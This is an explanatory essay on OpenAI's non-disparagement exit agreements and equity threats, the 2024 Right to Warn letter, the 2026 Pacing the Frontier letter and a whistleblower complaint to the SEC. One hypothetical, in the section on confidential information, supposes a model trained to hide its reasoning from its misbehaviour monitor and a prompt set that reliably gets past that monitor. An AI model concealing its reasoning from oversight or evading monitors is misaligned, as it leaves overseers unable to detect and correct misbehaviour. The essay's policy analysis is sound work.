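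OpenAI gave a better answer in June, in a policy document it shared through the software staff use to manage their equity. CNBC reported that current and former employees would now have the same sales limit. People who had joined competitors would no longer be excluded from the main sale. OpenAI also said it would not enforce any term that forced holders to sell their units back at "fair market value", and that it would revise its documents accordingly.

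OpenAI would still give current employees priority if people wanted to sell more units than investors wanted to buy. Suppose investors offered to buy $1 billion of units, current employees wanted to sell $900 million and former employees wanted to sell $400 million. Former employees could then sell only $100 million, a quarter of what they wanted. OpenAI also left open whether former employees could join its "donation rounds", in which current staff had been able to give units to charity and receive a tax benefit.

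Later sales suggest that OpenAI kept the main promise, since former employees as a group could sell again. Fortune noted that the looser rules for the December 2024 sale might let Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all leaders of Anthropic, sell any OpenAI shares they held. In August 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that current and former employees planned to take part in the next large sale. These reports don't rule out that OpenAI quietly excluded a particular critic. Its promise to revise documents concerned forced buybacks, not the manager's general power under section 7.9 to decide who takes part.

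### Whether everyone received the memo

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, which left it unclear whether the rest would be released. About a week after the memo, the *Canaries* post counted only five people who had publicly reported their release, out of more than 500 who might have signed. The post raised the concern that OpenAI might have released ordinary staff but not the people whose criticism would matter most. Outsiders would have found this very hard to detect, because anyone left out would still have been bound not to mention the agreement.

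The post proposed a way around the problem, which it called a "non-disparagement canary". The name comes from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website saying that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If the notice disappears, readers can guess that the company has received one. Former OpenAI employees who were free to speak would say so in public, and each new statement would be stronger evidence that those who stayed silent were not.

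Piper was "quite confident" that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the memo later told her they had received their release, and many others had since confirmed the same. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. She also argued that OpenAI would have gained little by secretly leaving people out, and would have caused a great deal of anger if anyone found out.

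Piper's first half-dozen contacts had all been released, which is good evidence that the release was widespread, but such a small group could easily have missed a short list of exceptions. If OpenAI had released only half of the signatories, the chance that six randomly chosen signatories would all have been released is 0.5⁶, about 1.6%. If it had left out one in ten, the chance would be 0.9⁶, about 53%. People who talk to journalists also aren't a random sample, although Piper said that her contacts had no obvious trait that OpenAI could have used to single them out.

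Hilton, who had received the release himself, gave reasons that make the small number of public confirmations less suspicious. He said some people were still deciding what to say, while others disliked controversy or had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway. He added that some worried about the remaining legal ambiguity and other ways the company could retaliate. One participant in the discussion was still surprised that people in policy and safety-testing jobs, whose credibility depended on their independence, had not said publicly that they were free of the terms.

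According to Piper, former employees who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the email, but OpenAI reliably released them if they wrote to its HR department. Someone who left in 2018 and paid little attention to the news in May 2024 may still believe that the clause applies.

### What the leadership knew

Altman's colleagues described the equity threat as a mistake that had gone unnoticed. Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote. OpenAI said elsewhere that it had noticed the problem in February and begun changing the papers in April. The correction was slow on either account, since exit papers with the old terms, signed by Lightcap, were still in use on 29 April, and OpenAI's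 representatives were pressing people to sign that spring.

Kwon and Lightcap signed exit papers that stated the threat openly, so either would have understood the arrangement if he had read them.

It is less clear whether Altman knew. Gizmodo wrote that the leaked documents suggested he did. He had signed the Aestas agreement, which contained a provision about cancelling equity, thirteen months before he apologised for such a provision.

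Altman's statement can, however, be read narrowly, because he referred to a provision "in our previous exit docs", which other executives had signed. The Aestas agreement does not mention criticism, so he could have read all of it without learning that OpenAI was using people's equity to obtain lifelong silence. But many readers probably took him to mean that he knew of no power to cancel vested equity, which is harder to reconcile with what he signed.

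Some critics argued that Altman must have known, because he could not have believed that everyone who left was promising lifelong silence without getting anything in return. That argument assumes he knew they were making the promise. In 2026 he testified that he had been the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity (Lopatto, 2026). This is a small point in his favour, because he would have had less personal reason than his colleagues to study the terms. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon sent an apology.

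### Statements in Musk v. OpenAI

The exit agreements came up again in Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, added a declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his role in them. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

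Markov based this on a company-wide meeting. According to Futurism, Altman told staff there that he had not known about the clause, and Vox published the documents with Altman's signature soon afterwards. Markov knew firsthand that Altman had repeated his denial to employees, but his conclusion that it was a lie, at least as Futurism described it, came from documents that were public by then. He worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity.

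Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her. OpenAI's lawyers therefore had no occasion to cross-examine Markov on it.

One of the twelve, Rosie Campbell, testified when the case went to trial in Oakland in 2026. On 7 May she told the jury that OpenAI had come to focus less on research and more on products, and that she had left after learning that it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) account of her testimony does not mention exit agreements. The jury also saw recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, a former board member who had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

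Musk's lawyer later told Altman that four witnesses, McCauley, Sutskever, Mira Murati and Helen Toner, had testified under oath that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it, The Mendocino Voice reported. The testimony bears on his general credibility, but it is weak evidence about the exit papers because none of the reported testimony describes anyone telling him about those terms before 2024. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict did not decide whether Altman had told the truth about the agreements.

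### What former employees said once they could speak

Former employees first talked about the agreement itself. Within about a week of the memo, Hilton, Barnes and the man from 2017 were publicly describing what they had signed. The contract's secrecy paragraph had forbidden those statements, so they are the best evidence that it had kept information from the public.

Evidence about wider criticism is much harder to interpret. Hilton criticised OpenAI's use of the agreements and later joined the 2025 brief, which accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The old clause would probably have covered both statements. But the brief was a response to a corporate restructuring that OpenAI announced after the memo, so it cannot show what Hilton would have said earlier.

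Others who signed the brief had never been under the clause. Kokotajlo had refused it, and Gretchen Krueger had either refused it or never received it. Campbell left at the end of 2024, months after OpenAI said it was removing the clause from its standard papers. Leike had criticised the company before the memo.

In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave one of the more detailed accounts. According to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him after he shared a memo about its poor cybersecurity with the board, while OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. His account became public soon after the release memo, but the timing alone does not show that the non-disparagement clause had been stopping him from speaking.

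Far fewer people spoke out in the summer of 2024 than one would expect if the non-disparagement clause had been the main thing keeping hundreds of them from making serious accusations. Perhaps most had little to say. But confidentiality still kept them from giving evidence, and some criticisms were out of date, since a warning about a 2022 product launch was of little use two years later. People who still held units also had a financial reason to stay quiet, even if OpenAI never threatened them again, because a damaging enough criticism could reduce the value of those units.

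## The Right to Warn letter of June 2024

OpenAI's release memo freed most former employees to criticise the company but left their confidentiality agreements in force. Twelve days later, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It called on AI companies to tolerate criticism about risk, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and let staff disclose confidential information publicly if those channels failed.

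The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell anyone else. They wrote that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", but that confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies themselves. They added that whistleblower laws were not enough, because many of the risks that worried them came from conduct that was still legal.

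### Who signed

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and four of them still worked there. Five of the seven who had left gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The six anonymous signatories included all four current OpenAI employees, so Nanda was the only current employee of either company who signed by name.

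Press accounts differ on the signatories' affiliations. Verma and Tiku (2024) counted current and former Anthropic employees among them in the Washington Post article *OpenAI, Anthropic & Google DeepMind employees warn about AI risks*. The letter lists no current Anthropic employees and only one former employee, Nanda.

The well-known computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Hinton had left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, according to Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024).

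Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the letter, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had approached Kokotajlo after reading about OpenAI's exit papers, represented the signatories for free. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed partly to make clear that the demands applied to every leading lab, not just OpenAI.

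### Criticism and vested equity

Under the first principle, a company promises that it "will not enter into or enforce any agreement" that prohibits criticism of it over risk-related concerns. "Enter into" covers only future contracts, so a company that promised only this could still hold hundreds of former employees to the non-disparagement clauses they had signed. The word "enforce" extends the promise to those older contracts, though it does not require the company to delete the clauses. An assurance that it would not enforce them would be enough, provided the company kept to it.

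The company also promises not to retaliate against such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is broader than "cancelling" and would also cover excluding a critic from tender offers. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, his commentary on the letter, Saunders complained that OpenAI had still not clarified whether it might exclude people who disparaged it from these offers.

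If OpenAI had accepted this principle before 2024, it could not have enforced paragraph 14 of its exit agreement, the lifelong non-disparagement clause, against anyone who warned about its systems. It also could not have reclaimed a critic's equity under paragraph 11 or excluded the critic from tender offers. The principle has no exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements, which OpenAI left in place in May 2024, so it would also have covered senior people such as Ilya Sutskever.

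The letter's principle on risk-related criticism would have left the rest of the exit agreement in place. OpenAI could still have required the waiver of lawsuits and the extra confidentiality terms, and even kept the ban on criticism unrelated to risk, such as a complaint about pay. Saunders quoted a version of the principle without the words "risk-related", which would have protected that complaint too. Under the narrower published wording, a former employee has to work out, perhaps under threat of a lawsuit, whether a remark about her old managers counts as risk-related.

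### Confidential information and trade secrets

A ban on non-disparagement clauses protects opinions and facts that are already public. The other principles concern employees' inside knowledge, and Saunders's definitions help distinguish the kinds of information this includes.

Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause harm in the future. Confidential information is anything about the company that is not public. Trade secrets and other intellectual property are the part of it that describes how the company's systems work and that another organisation could use to replicate them, reducing the company's competitive advantage. Internal discussions are confidential but are not normally trade secrets, and Saunders said the same of safety systems that give no competitive advantage.

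Under the second principle, companies would set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" means that employees should be able to check for themselves that the company cannot identify them. Saunders wanted all the recipients to get the report at the same time, so that nobody inside the company could suppress it first. His example of a bad system was a telephone line to one board member who could tell who was calling and might want to keep an embarrassing matter quiet.

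The independent organisation would receive confidential details and keep them secret. Saunders hoped it would be credible enough to tell the public, without revealing the evidence, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. People would then have a reason to believe the warning even though they couldn't check it.

The third principle calls for "a culture of open criticism" in which employees may raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets are "appropriately protected". Saunders reads this as covering confidential information that is not a trade secret. If managers openly say in meetings that they do not care whether their system makes fair decisions, an employee could repeat that in public, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. He did not mean to protect everything staff might post.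 In one of his examples of misuse, an employee uses a company's monthly invitation to discuss safety work to make a complaint about her manager that has nothing to do with the systems she is building.

In a hypothetical case, an employee learns that a new training method has made a model better at hiding its reasoning from the software that monitors it for misbehaviour. She could tell the public any of four things.

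| What she tells the public | Kind of information | How the principles treat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careless about monitoring | Opinion | The company may not punish it |
| Managers knew that monitoring had got worse and cut the follow-up tests from four weeks to one | Confidential | She may say it under the principle on open criticism |
| A set of instructions that reliably gets past the monitor | Confidential, but probably not a trade secret | The trade-secret exception does not clearly forbid it |
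| How the new training method works | Trade secret | She may reveal it only as a last resort, and only as far as necessary |

The statement "monitoring got worse after we changed how we train the model", which is not in the table, is the hardest to classify. A competitor could not copy the method from that sentence, but it would learn that a new method exists and that the company thinks it worth keeping despite the side effect. That might tell the competitor's researchers where to look. If the employee said only that monitoring has become less reliable, she would protect the secret but give outside experts much less to check. The independent organisation would be useful here because she could give it the full explanation in private.

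### Going public as a last resort

The fourth principle commits the company not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Saunders took confidential information to include trade secrets. Employees must not release more than they need to, and they must first try an adequate anonymous process if one exists. If none exists, they may go straight to the public.

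An adequate process must reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. OpenAI had an anonymous hotline in June 2024 but did not mention such a body when it responded to the letter. If it had adopted only the fourth principle, its employees could have gone to the press immediately. The signatories meant this as an incentive, since a company could restrict public disclosure by creating an adequate process.

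It is harder to tell when a process has failed. Saunders gave the example of a company whose policy allows it thirty days to explain how it will address a concern. An employee named Eve reports one and hears nothing for thirty days. She then speaks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. In a second example, Eve ignores a working channel and posts an angry message containing intellectual property. Saunders considered this wrong.

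But a company might reply on the twentieth day that it has studied Eve's concern, disagrees and will launch anyway. The process may have worked, with competent people considering the evidence and reaching a different view, or they may have dismissed a sound warning because the launch was valuable. The signatories did not say who decides which has happened. If Eve decides alone, any employee who loses an argument can declare the process a failure, but if the company decides, the permission to go public means very little.

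A court or other neutral body could decide afterwards whether Eve's belief was reasonable, which is roughly how European whistleblower law works. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarises the rules for its European staff, under which the law may protect someone who goes to the media if she has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. The law may also protect her if she reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger, that the authority would expose her to retaliation, or that somebody would destroy evidence. These tests are much clearer than "failed", but they apply to possible breaches of EU law and so would not cover every lawful risk. Saunders acknowledged that the letter's principles were "not fully precise" and would need more detail in practice.

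### The dispute over public disclosure

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections must exist but called the letter "a serious error". He thought it amounted to "carte blanche" for safety staff to disclose whatever they saw fit, as Zvi quotes him. He would have preferred a request only to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

Part of his complaint was that the request was "arbitrarily broad and underdefined". Saunders's definition of a risk-related concern is broad. Almost any product "could cause harm", and a determined employee could describe most grievances about an AI company as concerns about its systems. Hilton wanted a broad definition because he hoped to win support both from people worried about present-day unfairness and from people worried about catastrophe. OpenAI has since adopted an equally broad one. Its 2026 policy defines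 an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society.

A wide definition does little damage in rules on who may use an internal hotline or voice an opinion, but it matters much more in rules on who may publish secrets. The principle on public disclosure would be easier to defend if it covered only serious dangers, perhaps using the "substantial and specific" standard from federal whistleblower law.

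Achiam also warned that disclosing a lab's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions. OpenAI similarly told Android Authority that it was concerned about disclosures to "bad actors" who could misuse the technology. The letter's protection for trade secrets does not fully address these concerns, because it protects the company against competitors who want to copy a system. Instructions for defeating a safety monitor may be very useful to an attacker even if they don't help anyone copy the system. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information "unnecessarily", which would rule out publishing such instructions in most cases. An explicit ban on details that help people cause harm would have been better.

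Achiam also worried about trust. He said lab leaders had long let staff voice worries about AI risk in public, on the understanding that nobody shared confidential information. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to block a launch or denounce it afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues there had included her in launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that a company can welcome internal objections, but weaker evidence of how her colleagues would treat someone who might later go to a newspaper.

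There are also reasons to doubt that OpenAI's staff were as free as Achiam described. The company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The letter contained no confidential information, yet all four of its current OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous. They may have wanted to avoid publicity, but they would have had less reason to hide their names if they had believed that only leaks would get them into trouble.

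Zvi took a middle position. He did not think the fourth principle let staff disclose whatever they liked, but he thought it went too far, because the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage and no company could credibly promise never to retaliate. He preferred that people who believe the danger is grave enough break the rules and accept the consequences. But he distinguished between firing someone, taking their equity and suing them, and thought it reasonable to ask that companies, at a minimum, not sue or blacklist whistleblowers.

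That distinction suggests a narrower promise. A company could give up the right to sue an employee who publishes its secrets or to touch her vested equity, but keep the right to dismiss her, so that product teams could exclude someone they no longer trusted. A current employee would still risk her job, but a former employee would be almost completely protected, because the company cannot dismiss her and would have given up its main means of retaliating against her.

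Some signatories have found or kept jobs at AI labs despite the blacklist. Saunders and Ziegler later joined Anthropic, and AIWI reports that Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. All three have rare skills and revealed no secrets, so their careers are weak evidence of what would happen to someone who revealed secrets.

### Whether internal channels are enough

In response to the letter, OpenAI told Android Authority that its internal channels included an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by members of its board and safety leaders. According to AIWI, the hotline started in April 2024 and the committee was formed in late May, so neither had much of a record yet.

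The case for internal channels is that colleagues can judge a technical concern better than a journalist can, and can fix the problem without publicising it. Nobody in this dispute rejected that, and the signatories asked for a better internal process before anything else. Hilton objected that internal channels work badly when the company itself has broken a promise. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for testing models for dangerous abilities. He thought the plan was well drafted but that a team under commercial pressure might get too little time to carry out the tests. An employee who noticed this could complain only to the company that had set the schedule.

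Two former employees said they had raised concerns inside OpenAI. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed. Leopold Aschenbrenner said the personnel department gave him an official warning for sending the board his security memo, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. The public has only his account of those conversations, and OpenAI disputes the reason for his dismissal. If he is right, employees risked their jobs by taking concerns even to the board. Kokotajlo described a more ordinary problem that no hotline can prevent, in which somebody senior hears a concern and does not act on it.

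### How the companies answered

OpenAI did not say whether it accepted the four principles. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The company also told Android Authority that it had released all former employees from non-disparagement agreements, but did not mention the exception for mutual agreements. Google declined to comment to The New York Times.

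AIWI's history of what followed lists new policies and laws but no company that has adopted all four principles. OpenAI has come closer to some of them. It first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and the January 2026 version can be compared with what the signatories wanted.

OpenAI now tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", including Congress, without notifying the company first. Its anonymous line partly meets the letter's demand for a safe channel. OpenAI says it cannot use technical data to identify an anonymous reporter, but its own compliance team manages the line and decides whether a safety concern goes higher. The policy provides no independent expert body. It covers people who currently work for OpenAI and mentions former employees only in its rules for the European Union.

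The policy differs greatly from the letter's proposals on public criticism and disclosure. OpenAI lists "media leaks" of confidential information as misconduct and gives employees no general permission to go public when other channels fail. An employee would also struggle to show that the internal channel had failed. OpenAI normally promises an update within thirty days on a report of misconduct but sets no such deadline for a safety concern. The compliance team may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision.

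Anthropic took a smaller step in December 2025, when it published its policy on reporting suspected breaches of its safety plan, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Meta has acted against the letter's first principle. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

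### Pacing the Frontier

Two years after thirteen people signed the Right to Warn letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named. Saunders, Ziegler, Nanda and Achiam signed by name. Achiam wrote that the idea was "worth serious consideration" but hoped the resulting powers would not be excessive.

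The 2026 letter does not show that AI employees are no longer afraid to speak, because the signatories of the two letters asked for very different things. In 2024 they wanted companies to give up power over their own staff. In 2026 they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta…* that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter, so employees at either firm who signed were agreeing with their employer.

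Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, stayed anonymous. The share was about 22% at Anthropic and OpenAI combined, and 35% at Google, which had not endorsed the letter in the same way when it came out. One would expect this difference if people felt safer signing something their company had approved, but it could also reflect different habits at the three firms. Some people may also have feared online harassment more than they feared their managers.

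Andrew Trask, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), estimated from LinkedIn employee numbers that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter. Most of the others may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen it, so the figures don't show how many kept quiet because they were worried about their jobs.

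Some signatories did criticise their employers by name. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". A current OpenAI employee probably would not have signed such a comment in June 2024, when four of them withheld their names from a request for a hotline. But Scholz and Edwards-Appell gave opinions about risks that their industry's leaders also discuss in public. Neither gave the kind of warning the 2024 signatories wanted companies to protect, such as revealing an internal test result or accusing a named manager of ignoring one.

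Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, also signed the 2026 letter by name. Fortune (2026) reported that he resigned some weeks later to warn the public about the risks AI companies were taking.

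## The complaint to the SEC under Rule 21F-17

On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the sale of shares and other investments. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint with the SEC and wanted Gensler to make sure the agency acted on it. Less than four weeks earlier, the Right to Warn letter had asked AI companies to give up some of their power over staff. The whistleblowers argued that part of this power had never been lawful at OpenAI, because a securities rule forbids anyone to impede reports to the SEC.

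The complaint is confidential, but the letter became public on 13 July, when The Washington Post reported it. Senator Chuck Grassley's office then shared a copy that whistleblowers had given it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers' lawyer said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) that they wanted the SEC to investigate both the agreements and any misconduct that the agreements might have scared employees out of disclosing.

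### What the rule forbids

Congress set up the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Someone whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects. Employers could weaken this incentive with contracts that discourage reporting, so the SEC issued Rule 21F-17, which took effect in August 2011.

The rule's main sentence, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, provides that "no person may take any action to impede" someone from contacting the SEC's staff directly about a possible securities violation. Its one example is enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to. The only exception is for certain agreements about what a lawyer learns while representing a client. Because the violation need only be "possible", an employee doesn't have to prove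 fraud before contacting the SEC.

The rule applies to private companies because it restricts any "person". The lawyer Keith Paul Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, remarked that its wording could cover anyone. In September 2023 the SEC (2023) used it against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, and an SEC regional director warned that "both private and public companies" had to comply. OpenAI was also private in 2024, but it raised money from investors and paid its staff partly in units. Securities law forbids fraud in private sales too, so OpenAI's employees could well have had information of interest to the SEC.

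A company can break the rule with a clause it never uses. The SEC considers asking someone to sign an "action" in itself, and believes a clause can discourage a report as soon as the employee reads it. In its first case under the rule, against the engineering firm KBR, the SEC (2015) found a violation even though it identified no apparent instance in which the company had stopped anyone from contacting the agency. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) also found a violation, although the agency said it was unaware of any enforcement of the clause or of anyone who had kept quiet because of it.

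A company could argue that this reads the rule too broadly, because the rule's own example involves enforcing a contract or threatening to, and a clause forgotten in a severance agreement involves neither. A judge might find that persuasive, but none has had to decide it. *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026) notes that every case so far has ended in a settlement. A company that can settle for $148,000, as Foot Locker did, has little reason to pay for years of litigation over the meaning of "impede".

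OpenAI would have had more trouble making the argument than Foot Locker, because its representatives had warned departing staff about their equity. But those warnings pressured staff to accept the terms, and nobody has reported OpenAI threatening anyone for contacting the SEC.

### What the whistleblowers alleged

*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), published by the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists four defects in OpenAI's agreements. The documents the whistleblowers gave the SEC are not public and may have included employment contracts as well as exit papers. The best available comparison is the General Release that Vox published in May 2024, which fits some of the allegations better than others.

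One allegation was that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses did not exempt disclosures of securities violations to the SEC. Paragraph 14 of the release, which contains the promise not to disparage, has no such exemption. It preserves labour-law rights that nobody can waive and lets the employee comply with the law or a valid order. But under paragraph 5, "nothing herein" prevents the employee from giving information to any state or federal agency. "Herein" normally refers to the whole contract, so OpenAI could reply that paragraph 5 supplied the exemption. A worried employee might not have connected the two provisions, because they are nine paragraphs apart and the agencies that paragraph 5 names as examples deal with discrimination and labour relations.

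The whistleblowers also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Paragraph 12 of OpenAI's release forbids any disclosure of proprietary information "without the prior written consent of OpenAI's Chief Operating Officer" and makes no exception for disclosures to officials. The company would again have had to rely on paragraph 5.

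Aaron Nicodemus reports in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that the letter also accused OpenAI of making employees notify it of their communications with regulators. The term in the release is narrower, requiring an employee who receives an order from a court or government agency to promptly report it in writing to the personnel department. An employee who called the SEC on her own initiative would not have had to report the call. But if the SEC then sent her a formal demand for documents, she might have had to tell OpenAI, which would then have learned that an investigation existed and whom the investigators had approached.

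Another complaint was that the agreements themselves had to be kept secret. If a contract violates the securities rule, keeping its terms secret hides evidence of the violation. Paragraph 10 of the release required this secrecy, except for disclosures required by law and rights that cannot be waived.

The last allegation was that OpenAI made employees give up the whistleblower awards Congress had meant them to receive. In paragraph 5, the employee waives "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency or someone else pursues claims on her behalf. OpenAI had a respectable defence. The waiver arguably did not cover whistleblower awards, because the SEC is not pursuing an employee's claim when it fines a company, and an award is payment for information. But few researchers reading the paragraph in the week before their deadline would have seen that distinction, and most would have concluded that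 they could talk to the government but not be paid for it.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce every contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, including those with employees and investors, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. They wanted OpenAI to tell all current and former employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC. They also asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement and order it to correct the "culture of secrecy" its agreements had created.

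OpenAI had already stopped enforcing most non-disparagement clauses by then. The whistleblowers asked for fines even where a company had fixed its contracts, and for awards to people who report illegal agreements (Whistleblower Network News, *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, 2024). The argument for such fines is that a company would otherwise risk nothing by using an unlawful clause until somebody noticed. OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong responded in July that the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms". Her response addressed one of the four alleged defects but not the other three, which concerned consent, secrecy and awards.

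### Trade-secret immunity and obstruction of justice

Employees may fear trade-secret law more than their contracts, because stealing trade secrets can be a crime. Kohn told The Washington Post that OpenAI's agreements threatened staff with prosecution under trade-secret law and with "severe sanctions", without recognising their right to report to the government.

That right comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, one of the other statutes Kohn's firm cited. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), a person can't be held criminally or civilly liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal, which the public can't read. So an OpenAI engineer who suspected fraud could have described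 a secret training method in confidence to an SEC investigator, if the method was relevant to the suspected fraud.

The act also requires employers to include a notice of this immunity, or a reference to a policy that explains it, in any contract with an employee or contractor that governs confidential information. The penalty for failing to do so is mild, since the employer only loses the ability to recover punitive damages and legal fees under the act from someone who did not receive the notice. Paragraph 12 of OpenAI's release contains no such notice, though the confidentiality agreement attached to it may have had one.

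The immunity has two limits that matter for AI employees. It requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover a report about a dangerous but lawful product, even one made privately to an official. The statute also grants immunity under trade-secret law without mentioning contract claims, so a company may still be able to sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. Rule 21F-17 largely protects employees from such suits over reports to the SEC.

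Kohn's firm also suggested that OpenAI might have broken the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Whistleblower Network News describes the relevant provision as an obstruction-of-justice law but cites section 1514A, a civil ban on retaliation that applies mainly to listed companies. The criminal provision, section 1513(e), carries up to ten years in prison for knowingly harming a person, with intent to retaliate, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. A prosecutor would have to prove that an executive meant to punish someone who had spoken to the authorities. This was the weakest of the legal claims because the published allegations concern the wording of contracts.

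### How OpenAI's terms compare with earlier cases

KBR's clause resembled OpenAI's consent requirement. The company made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement forbidding them to discuss their interviews "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", as quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2015). The statement warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. OpenAI's release required consent from the chief operating officer instead of the legal department, but it also included the general permission in paragraph 5. KBR didn't add a sentence protecting reports to federal agencies until it settled.

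From 2020 to 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities asked customers who received more than $1,000 in credits or settlements to keep the matter confidential. They could answer questions from the SEC but could not contact it voluntarily, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). Paragraph 14 of OpenAI's release, taken alone, has much the same flaw, since it lets an employee obey an order but not volunteer information. Paragraph 5, however, lets her do both.

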